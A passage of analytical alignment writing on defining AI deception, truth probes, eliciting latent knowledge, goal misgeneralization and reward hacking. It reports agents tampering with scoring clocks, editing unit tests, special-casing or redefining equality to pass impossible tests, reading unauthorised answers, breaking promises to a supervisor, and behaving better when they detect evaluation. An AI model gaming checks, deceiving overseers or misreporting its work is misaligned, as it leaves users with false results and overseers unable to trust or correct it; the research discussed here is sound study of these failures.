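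All three clauses hold when S is weak. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat, so S bluffs to prevent the attack. T acts as though it had seen that S is strong, which is false and which S does not believe.

Clause 3 doesn't require S to believe that φ is false. That requirement would exclude the bluff, because S defends whatever its type, so by the behavioural test it doesn't believe that it is weak either. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) cites a common definition on which an AI lies if it states something it believes to be false. Combined with the behavioural test of belief, that definition would excuse any liar who acts the same way whatever the truth is.

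### Misleading truths and convenient ignorance

Suppose the workshop saw spins for eight seconds after the power goes off. The robot wants Ben to clear away an offcut, so it switches the saw off and immediately tells him, "The power is off." Ben concludes that the blade has stopped and reaches for the wood. The robot's statement is true, so it satisfies a specification that requires every statement to be true. The causal-game definition still counts it as deception, because the robot intends Ben's decision, Ben falsely believes that the blade has stopped, and the robot does not share that belief.

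However, the definition detects the robot's deception only if someone checks the right proposition. The checking program that Sahbane and colleagues describe takes the proposition φ as an input. If the owner enters "the power is off", Ben's belief is true and the program finds no deception. Weld and Etzioni's lists of protected conditions have the same weakness, because they cover only what the owner remembered to include.

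The robot could also avoid finding out whether the blade has stopped. If it has no view and tells Ben that the blade is still, clause 3 holds, so ignorance alone does not exempt it from the definition of deception. But if the robot leaves its blade sensor off, assumes that the blade has stopped, and moves its own arm accordingly, then by the behavioural test it believes that the blade has stopped, because it would have acted differently if it had observed the blade spinning. Clause 3 then fails, and the definition does not count the robot's statement as deception. An optimizer that chooses which sensors to read can therefore avoid counting as deceptive by misleading itself first. The owner could forbid this by requiring the robot to check, but would then have to specify what it must check and when.

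The wording can also be too strict, because it doesn't connect S's action to T's false belief. For example, Ben agrees to take his lunch break while the saw cools, but only because his watch is fast and he thinks it is noon. If the robot suggested the break and knows the real time, all three clauses hold, even though the robot said nothing about the time.

Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways of training S not to deceive. The first removes S's influence over T during training. This produced honest behaviour in the bluffing game, but S learned nothing in a second game, where it could gain only by informing T. The second method, shielding, checks each better-scoring policy against the definition in every possible setting before adopting it. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games, but checking every setting is feasible only because the games are tiny. Nobody can write down a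 complete game for a conversation with a language model, which is one reason to look for beliefs inside the network instead.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault, where an AI system protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. A search program chooses a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. A forecast can look good because the actions stop a thief or because they tamper with the camera. To forecast the false picture, the predictor must represent the tampering in some way.

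The proposal is to train another component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters fit those answers. A direct translator converts the predictor's account of the situation into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. The table shows their answers to the question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?"

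| Situation | Diamond | Training answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quiet night | there | yes | yes | yes |
| theft in full view | gone | no | no | no |
| crude fake that the labeller overlooks | gone | yes | no | yes |
| hacked camera | gone | none | no | yes |

If the training data contain only situations like those in the first two rows, the reporters have exactly the same loss, and nobody knows which one training will find. Situations like the third row make the problem worse. Suppose people answer 10,000 training questions and make 20 mistakes of this kind. The direct translator's answers differ from the labels on those 20 questions, while the human simulator's match every label, so training that fits the labels more closely favours the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, because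 the tie is enough of a problem without them.

The human simulator resembles the interpretations in Putnam's 1980 argument, which apply observational words correctly and are wrong only about what nobody can observe. Under it, "the diamond is on the pedestal" means "a person who saw this would think the diamond is on the pedestal", and the two claims agree wherever people can see what is happening. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a search for any mapping from the AI system's concepts to ours may find the human simulator, which translates the observations correctly and fills in the rest as a person would.

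More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on having more sensors than the AI system can fool. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal that uses pairs of situations with identical camera images, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has taken it. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn that reward without being accurate, for example if its answers depended on the thief's choice of tools.

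### Contrast-Consistent Search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid relying on human answers. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). They reasoned that truth has a logical structure few other features share, so a probe whose outputs have that structure has probably found the truth.

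Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and x⁻ is the question followed by "No". The probe gives each statement a probability p of being true, and training minimizes the average over all questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. The second term penalizes hedging, since otherwise the probe could reach zero loss by assigning 0.5 to everything. A probe that assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

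Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Averaged over five language models, its accuracy was 71.2 per cent, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on correct labels. They left a sixth model out of the average because it had been trained on most of the datasets. When they put wrongly answered questions before each new one, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS accuracy on the same model's activations went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This was encouraging evidence that a probe can find correct answers that a model does not give.

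### The proof that arbitrary features fit

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the structure is not unique to truth. If h is any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and the probe gives p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, then the first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is zero. With twenty questions there are 1,048,576 such functions, all with zero loss, and only one gives the right answer to every question.

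The second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Given any probe and any desired set of answers, we can replace the probe's probability p with 1 − p on each question where its answer differs from the desired one. The new probe scores exactly as well as the old one under a slightly corrected version of the loss.

The theorems prove that these probes exist, but they don't show that training finds them or that a simple linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training finds. They took film reviews that a probe should classify as positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Using activations from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, they trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points and also tried two standard clustering methods. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 per cent.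 The clustering methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100 per cent accuracy.

No real dataset contains a distraction this crude, so they tried others. When the prompt included a random opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. In another test, Alice disliked capitalism and always misclassified texts about companies, but the prompt did not include her answer for the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer for companies and performed fairly well on other topics, while the clustering methods usually stayed accurate. Probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that the unsupervised methods find the most prominent feature, which is sometimes the truth.

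### How the arbitrary probes compare with a permutation

This case resembles Putnam's argument. Burns and colleagues stated a structural condition and hoped that only the intended feature would meet it, but the proof constructs other features that meet it equally well. Newman's objection to Russell, that we learn little about things by knowing only their structure, applies almost unchanged.

But a permutation preserves the truth value of every sentence in a language, while these probes preserve only the relation that a statement and its negation get opposite answers. Two of these probes may therefore give different answers about whether the blade is moving, and if the robot acts on the answer, the choice of probe can determine whether Ben loses his fingers.

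One of the rivals does come close to a permutation. If a probe exchanges "true" and "false" throughout, a statement and its negation still get opposite answers, so CCS can't determine which label means true. Burns and colleagues scored accuracy using whichever labelling did better. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the correct one. "A and B" is true only if both parts are, but with the labels exchanged, it is labelled "true" if either part is. Even this swap is harmless only if whoever reads the answers swaps them back.

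A better method that enforced every logical relation among the statements would rule out a random "Banana", which has nothing to do with whether a conjunction follows from its parts. The remaining candidates would be the logically consistent sets of answers, and by the completeness theorem each has a model. The truth is one such set, and Alice's opinions are another if she is consistent. The completeness argument allows models that differ on a sentence left open, so it is a better guide to this problem than the permutation theorem. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have the same difficulty, because language models represent the beliefs of many people to predict what they write.

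### Truth probes in 2026

Human labels rule out most arbitrary features, but only if the labelled examples separate truth from its alternatives. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which they do not. A prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the language model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer prescribed by the game always match, so training a probe on these conversations to detect truth produces the same probe as training it to detect the prescribed answer.

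Jayabahu measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards scores 0. Reinforcement learning had trained one version of the language model Gemma-2-9B to deceive every rival. On that version's conversations with rivals, the ally-trained truth probe scored 0.006 as a probe for the truth and 0.994 as a probe for the prescribed answer.

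When Jayabahu trained a probe on labelled conversations of both kinds, it scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. Someone using the earlier probe as a lie detector might instead have concluded that the language model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The new probe also had about twice as many examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. And because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be detecting a retained copy of it rather than a belief.

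Role-play adds another competing reading. If a language model plays a flat-earther, "what it believes" could mean the character's beliefs or those of the ordinary assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the assistant's beliefs for safety, because users see the same falsehood either way. They collected 8,916 responses from three language models and tested probes from earlier research. The table gives AUROC scores for four probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

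| Probe's training data | Truthful assistant, false persona | Both answers under the persona's prompt | Correct answer disobeys an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| characters with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| such statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

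In the first column, a probe can succeed just by recognising the persona's prompt. The test in the second column removes that clue. In the last column, the instruction was to answer in square brackets, and the probes compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. Most of the earlier probes ranked the wrong answer higher, so they had apparently learned something closer to "does as instructed" than to "true".

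The probe in the bottom row is von Klinski and colleagues' own. They added training examples in which the instructions require a false answer, so that no answer can be both obedient and true. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, but it also did best on the personas, which were not in its training data. There are probably more rivals to find. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for known rivals, but only 0.171 when both answers appeared under the persona's prompt.

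To explain such mixed results, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model has some internal features that track truth in general and others that track it only in particular domains. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as definitions, empirical facts or facts within a story, worked well on the other four but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the language model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so the earlier probes had missed a general feature.

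Training a system to be a helpful assistant may make sycophantic lies harder to detect. In Llama-70B, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before this training and 0.62 after. Jayabahu also cites a 2026 result by Taufeeque and colleagues, where probes' average score outside their own domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that never used the probes. Both results can occur without the system trying to hide anything.

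Developers could go further and reward a language model for passing a lie detector. The detector then becomes the checker, and the training algorithm can satisfy it by making the model honest or by making it evade detection. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave name both outcomes in the title of their 2025 paper, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. If the detector responds to obedience, for example, a model can earn the reward by obediently stating falsehoods. The probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested would therefore make poor training targets, even where they are adequate for monitoring.

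### Arvan's argument from infinitely many functions

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks no amount of such work can succeed. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, Arvan (2025) compares two functions a language model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every observation before that date fits both. The date has passed without this happening, but the argument works equally well with a later one.

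Arvan adds that there are always infinitely many misaligned functions like the second one. Interpretability research doesn't help, on this view, because its evidence also comes from a small sample of the situations the system might face. Arvan concludes that researchers can never reliably establish which interpretation of a goal a language model has learned, and that misalignment is always much more probable than alignment.

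The first part is logically correct. Finite evidence never entails a claim about all future cases, as David Hume and Nelson Goodman argued. The same applies to the workshop saw, whose motor might work normally until next Tuesday and then run backwards. The owner still has good reason to trust the motor, since nothing in its construction depends on the date.

It is a mistake to infer how likely an outcome is from the number of functions that produce it. Suppose a system has answered 100 yes-or-no questions truthfully and has 20 left. Of the 1,048,576 ways to continue, one is truthful throughout. If all of them were equally likely, each future answer would have a 50% chance of being truthful, however good the record so far. Language models that have learned arithmetic do far better than that on new sums, so the functions that fit the training data are evidently not all equally likely to result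 from training. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticizes a similar inference by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, that AI systems may well become schemers because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest cooperation.

Tests can also rule out particular competing readings. Jayabahu's two readings were indistinguishable on conversations with allies, but adding conversations with rivals separated them. Arvan is more persuasive about conditions that are too dangerous to create. No developer can safely give a language model real control over critical infrastructure to see whether it stays honest, and a simulation might differ in the respect that matters. In those cases people have to rely on an account of how training generalizes.

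Arvan's remedy needs such an account too. The article recommends policing AI systems and giving them incentives to behave, as societies do with people. But we could expect deterrence to work only if past responses to incentives predicted future ones, and Arvan rules out that kind of inference.

### Simplicity, inductive bias and natural abstractions

Lewis replied to Putnam that some things are more eligible than others to be what a word refers to. A learning system needs a similar ranking of functions to prefer "tell the truth" to "tell the truth until midnight". One candidate is simplicity, measured by length of description. The second function takes longer to describe because it adds a cutoff time and a different behavior afterward, so a preference for short descriptions counts against it, and against nearly all of Arvan's other examples.

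Favouring simplicity is less helpful against the human simulator. The question "What would a person conclude from this video?" contains no arbitrary date and may be easy to compute for a system that has learned to predict people. Christiano and colleagues tried several ways of penalizing complicated reporters and still found counterexamples. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) adds that, according to one mathematical theory of learning, training can select a simpler solution even if it is less accurate. Human values are complicated, so this bias may favour a crude and dangerous substitute for them.

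There is plenty of evidence that inductive bias, of which simplicity is only one form, determines which reading is learned, and it doesn't always favor a good one. Farquhar and colleagues' CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, yet some tracked Alice's view of companies and others tracked the truth. Jayabahu compared two truth probes on the same conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, one trained under the system prompt in use and one under a different prompt. Both scored perfectly with allies, but with rivals they scored 0.080 and 0.986. A developer who checked only the ally conversations would have had no reason to prefer either.

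The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is the closest counterpart to Lewis's view. It holds that the world's structure leads many different learning systems to similar concepts, so an AI system's idea of a diamond or a person should roughly match ours. If truth is such a concept, probes should find it in many networks, and it should apply across many subjects. Burns and colleagues' probes did transfer between unrelated tasks, and Ying and colleagues found general truth features that worked for definitions, stories and sycophantic lies.

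But when Ying and colleagues, in the same study, pushed a language model's activations along the general truth direction, its preference for correct answers weakened slightly, while domain-specific directions strengthened it. The general feature may therefore be present without having much effect on the answers. Also, "what is true", "what this person believes" and "what I have been told to say" may all be natural concepts, since each is useful to a system that predicts human text. Lewis's theory had a similar difficulty with rabbits and brief stages of rabbits. Naturalness is a good reason to dismiss "truth until midnight", but a much weaker reason to expect the direct translator.

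### Learning a wrong reading and searching for one

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct specification. Two settings of a network's parameters can both perform well in training but behave differently in new situations, and inductive bias and chance determine which one training produces. The paper calls the result goal misgeneralization if the system is still capable of the intended task in the new situation but competently does something else. This definition is about behaviour, so a system can meet it without representing a goal or wanting anything.

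In one of their cases, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it had an expert to follow. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed the bot skilfully around the obstacles and kept incurring penalties, although it could observe them. During training, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow your partner" had described success equally well.

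Language models do this too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher ten examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknown values that it had to ask the user for. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

This differs from specification gaming because the agent that follows the wrong bot fails even by the specification. The wrong goal scored no better than the right one in training, and the optimizer was not searching for it. More varied examples can separate the two goals, but more optimization on the same examples would leave them tied. In one simulated world, an agent trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept hoarding shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on longer episodes, some of which continued after the last monster was gone, went back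 to collecting apples.

An optimizer can, however, create the new situation itself. Another of Shah and colleagues' agents earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was unskilled, trying to "chop as fast as possible" and trying to "chop sustainably" would have led to much the same behaviour. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. In a version where the trees could not grow back after the last one fell, it drove them to extinction.

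In the SmartVault, training might produce the wrong reading, the human simulator, just because its answers matched the labels, without any pressure towards dishonesty. The search program then looks for an action sequence that passes the reporter's check. If hacking the camera is easier than stopping the thief, a thorough search will tend to find a plan for which the two readings of "the diamond is on the pedestal" give different answers, even though no such plan appeared in training.

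## When language-model agents search for loopholes and when they do not

The SmartVault's designers built a search program into it. With language-model agents, it is less clear where the search happens. Such an agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and reads the result before choosing the next. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, which tries many courses of action, scores them with a program called a grader, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. That training is an optimizer, but the trained agent may not be one. When the agent cheats on a test, it may have searched for a way to cheat, or it may be repeating a habit that training rewarded.

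It is also unclear whether a cheating agent misunderstands its instructions. On the misreading account, suggested by the claim about Putnam, the agent has settled on an unintended reading of its instructions and follows that reading faithfully. On the incentive account, the agent knows what the user wants but pursues the score anyway because training rewarded that. The workshop owner could correct a misreading by rewriting the rule, but a robot that already knows what the rule is for would learn nothing new from a clearer version.

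### METR's tests of o3

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. "Reward hacking" is its term for specification gaming by an AI system. METR found that OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 runs (30 per cent) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems such as making a program run faster. On one of these problems, o3 cheated in every run. On HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks, the rate was 0.7 per cent. This may be partly because the agent could read the scoring code in RE-Bench.

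*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) recounts one of METR's examples, in which the agent altered the clock function that the scoring program relied on. This is much like the tag swap in the workshop. The test still requires the program to finish quickly, but the agent has tampered with the clock that ties "quickly" to real time.

METR also asked o3 whether its behaviour had matched the user's intentions, and o3 answered no all ten times. A smaller exercise, *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, compared o3 with four other language models in scenarios adapted from METR and another group. It found that o3 gamed its tasks by far the most, often after being told not to.

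### Tests that no honest program can pass

Someone usually has to read through an agent's work to decide whether it passed a test legitimately. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by making a legitimate pass impossible. They took existing programming problems and had a language model alter the unit tests, which check that a program gives the expected output. In the "one-off" version, one expected output is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both the right output and a wrong one for the same input. The researchers told agents to follow the written description, to stop and report any test that contradicted it, and not to modify the tests. An agent can pass only by violating these instructions, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

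Each of the 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 short problems had a conflicting version and a one-off version. On the conflicting software tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent and o3 49 per cent. GPT-5 cheated 76 per cent of the time on the one-off software tasks but only 2.9 per cent of the time on the one-off short problems.

Suppose the conflicting tests require both f(2) = 4 and f(2) = 5. If *f* gives one output for each input and "=" means equality, no structure makes both statements true, so the specification has no model, intended or unintended. Some agents passed by editing the tests. Others made the program count its calls and give a different answer the second time, or recognise a test and treat it as a special case. Others redefined "equals" for their outputs so that comparisons came out true whatever the test expected.

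Redefining "equals" is the clearest case yet of an optimizer finding an unintended interpretation. The specification had no model under the intended meaning of its symbols, so the agent gave one symbol a new meaning. It left the other symbols alone and had to write code to make the change, so this differs from Putnam's permutation. Most cheating used other methods. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14 per cent of their cheating, while the Claude systems and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 per cent of theirs.

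### What changes the cheating rate

The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the short problems. Zhong and colleagues tried four versions on tests that conflicted with the problem description. The loosest asked the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests, and GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. That request is ambiguous, but the ambiguity can't have been the main cause, because both rates stayed above 85 per cent when the researchers removed the request to pass the tests. The strictest version, which told agents to stop if a test was flawed, lowered GPT-5's rate to 1 per cent and o3's to 33 per cent.

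On the larger software tasks, strict wording helped much less. It lowered GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50. Letting the agent end the task by flagging it for a person worked better. GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. This option gives the agent another way to finish without changing the description or the tests, so the drop suggests that the problem was incentives. But the agent could also infer from the option that some tasks contain mistakes, so the result doesn't entirely rule out a misunderstanding.

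Letting agents resubmit after a failed test raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 per cent, while the pass rate on the unaltered tasks rose from 80 to 83 per cent. This small effect came from search during the task rather than during training. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made agents worse at legitimate tasks.

### Measurements from 2026

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence from several developers that newer systems still game their tests. METR found a higher rate of detected cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public system it had evaluated with the same standard agent software. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which reports its safety tests, describes a case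 in which the system gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, one Anthropic agent in this study gamed its assignment after a programmer told it not to cheat or use workarounds. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes such behaviour as routine in current systems. Its examples include writing the expected answers into a program, training on the test set and downplaying problems.

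These findings can't be combined into a single current rate, because ImpossibleBench measures cheating on tasks that can be passed only by cheating, while METR's figures cover tasks that an agent can also solve honestly. Detected cases are also only a lower bound. Low rates may be misleading too, if systems behave better when they recognise a test. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two versions of an open language model that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version mentioned roughly twice as often that it might be in a test. The article also cites research by Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute that found such awareness makes systems look safer than they are.

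### What an admission can show

A system that had misread its instructions should classify its conduct as compliant. When o3 answers that its conduct did not match the user's intentions, it applies the intended reading correctly, so a lack of access to that reading can't explain the conduct. Similarly, a driver who slows down only for speed cameras understands the speed limit. Making the instructions logically airtight would not help much in such a case, because the agent can already identify which options they were meant to exclude.

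But o3's admission afterward is weak evidence of what it was considering while it worked. The question suggests the answer "no", and developers train language models to disapprove of cheating, so o3 may have judged its work as it would judge a stranger's, without having considered during the task whether it was cheating. The ten identical answers are also not ten independent pieces of evidence, because METR asked the same system the same question each time.

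A model may also tailor its answer to whoever is grading it. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that chose to side with users over the grader because it expected graders to reward that choice. If the researchers had seen only the answer, it would have suggested loyalty to users.

Text that a system writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence. In one transcript, a version of o3 promises a supervisor not to use an editing tool but plans to use it anyway, and in its reasoning it calls this "explicit deception". Højmark and colleagues chose the transcript for its clarity and had trained the system on documents about what its grader prefers, but the transcript does show the system correctly describing its own plan as deception.

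Other cases are ambiguous. In one ImpossibleBench task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop some database software from relying on outdated option names, but an altered test required the outdated names to take priority. The model satisfied the test and explained that this preserved "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Some gaming may therefore come from misreading, or from motivated reading, which people also do.

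### Changing what a system believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues found a test for reward-seeking that doesn't depend on a system's self-reports. They call a system reward-seeking to the extent that it bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. Such a system behaves identically to one that serves its users when the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers changed the system's beliefs about what the grader rewards to tell the two apart.

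Researchers wrote thousands of false documents, such as news articles and company memos, about who prefers what. In one set, the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python and users prefer an ordinary loop. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They trained one copy of the system on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. A copy that serves users should write loops after training on the first set and use the compact form after training on the second, while a reward-seeking copy should do the opposite. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, a helpful system might have inferred that users shared it.

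Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be how often a system uses feature *f* when it believes that the grader prefers *f* and a rival authority prefers the alternative. The measure is

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

where logit *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A positive value means that the system sides with the grader. The logarithm prevents the measure from shrinking merely because a feature is already very common or very rare.

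The researchers checked the method on three systems they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each system had been trained to please, but the system trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers then applied the method to four stages of an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so none of these was the o3 that OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later stages sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, whether the rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices between two of these rivals changed much less. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

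A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The system had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
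| late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The supervisor's request and the meaning of "promise" are the same in both columns. If the late system broke promises because it misunderstood them, its beliefs about the grader's preferences should hardly affect how often it did so. It was not acting on its developers' wishes either, since it broke the promise most often when it believed they wanted honesty. A test in which the system could falsify regulatory reports produced a similar pattern.

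The incentive explains the system's behaviour even if the misreading account is right. A defender of that account could argue that the system has learned to read every instruction as "do whatever the grader rewards" and follows this reading faithfully. Its behaviour is consistent with that description, but the reward selected this reading from infinitely many others.

Evidence from inside language models supports this. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic trained probes on Claude Fable 5 and found that it represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to game. When researchers steered its activations away from its representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of grader awareness, though not necessarily of cheating, in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the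 prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it.

The o3 result does not hold for every system. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open language model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning automatically makes a model side with the grader.

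### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait that its reward never mentions. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(w, z)

Here *z* is 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability. Suppose a tenth of an agent's answers involve thinking about the grader, and training makes those answers 1.5 times as likely. The covariance of *w* and *z* is then 0.05, so the frequency rises from 10 to 15 per cent. The paper's small simulation rewarded only a hidden quality of each action. A trait that correlated positively with this quality became more common, one that correlated negatively became rarer, and the frequency of a trait that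 no action displayed could not change.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

A small calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose each environment has a habit that works only there and starts with a weight of 0.01. Reward-seeking works everywhere but starts at 0.000001. Training lasts 120 rounds, divided equally among the environments, and each round multiplies the weight of whatever works in that environment by 1.1.

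| Environments | Final weight of each narrow habit | Final weight of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 927 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Reward-seeking gains the same amount in every row, but it comes out ahead in the last row because each narrow habit gets only 12 rounds of practice. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a more detailed toy model, in which enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability.

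Both calculations leave out that practice in one environment may not fully carry over to others, and that thinking about the grader takes effort that following a habit doesn't. Variety in the environments would also favor an honest general strategy, "do what the user wants", wherever the grader rewards it, so variety alone does not decide between honesty and reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has the advantage only where the grader makes mistakes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* presents four environments with such flaws, and language models trained in them often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

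The usual remedy for goal misgeneralization is to train on more varied examples. This is less reliable for a reward-seeking agent, because the agent can work out which behavior earns reward on the new examples and score well on them too.

### Turner's objection to the searching agent

Alex Turner, who helped develop attainable utility preservation, argues that an agent need not search for inputs that exploit errors in its own evaluation. If the robot rates its plans with an internal estimate of Ben's safety and looks for the plan with the highest rating, it has a reason to find plans that the estimate overrates. A robot that cares about Ben's safety itself has no such reason, just as Ben, who wants to keep his fingers, has no reason to look for optical illusions that would convince him he still has them.

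In Turner's alternative picture, particular situations trigger computations. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes one of Turner's examples, a robot that grabs trash whenever its trash detector responds to something near the centre of its view. Training strengthened this pattern because it led to reward, but the pattern doesn't involve any thought of reward. The robot may grab someone's lunch by mistake, but it won't arrange objects to set off the detector.

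If Turner's picture fits a given system, its cheating should look like habit, taking familiar forms in situations that resemble training and depending little on new beliefs about the grader. Some of the evidence fits this picture. The Claude systems and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, which could be a habit. The early o3 version was not very sensitive to its beliefs about the grader, and training Olmo 3 produced no detectable shift towards the grader. GPT-5 and o3 used four different methods, so they look more like systems that search for whatever will work. The late o3 version fits Turner's picture least well because it changed its behaviour according to documents about a grader's preferences, and its original training could not have given it habits suited to those preferences.

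This is all consistent with Turner's claim that agents need not become searchers of this kind, but it does show that ordinary training can produce them. Turner also points out that training can reinforce only what an agent does, and the simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* supports this. If the robot never moves the saw in training, it is never rewarded for moving it. This protection is weaker against reward-seeking, because an agent can practise "find out what the grader wants and do it" without misbehaving, and training will strengthen that strategy before it has led to any cheating.

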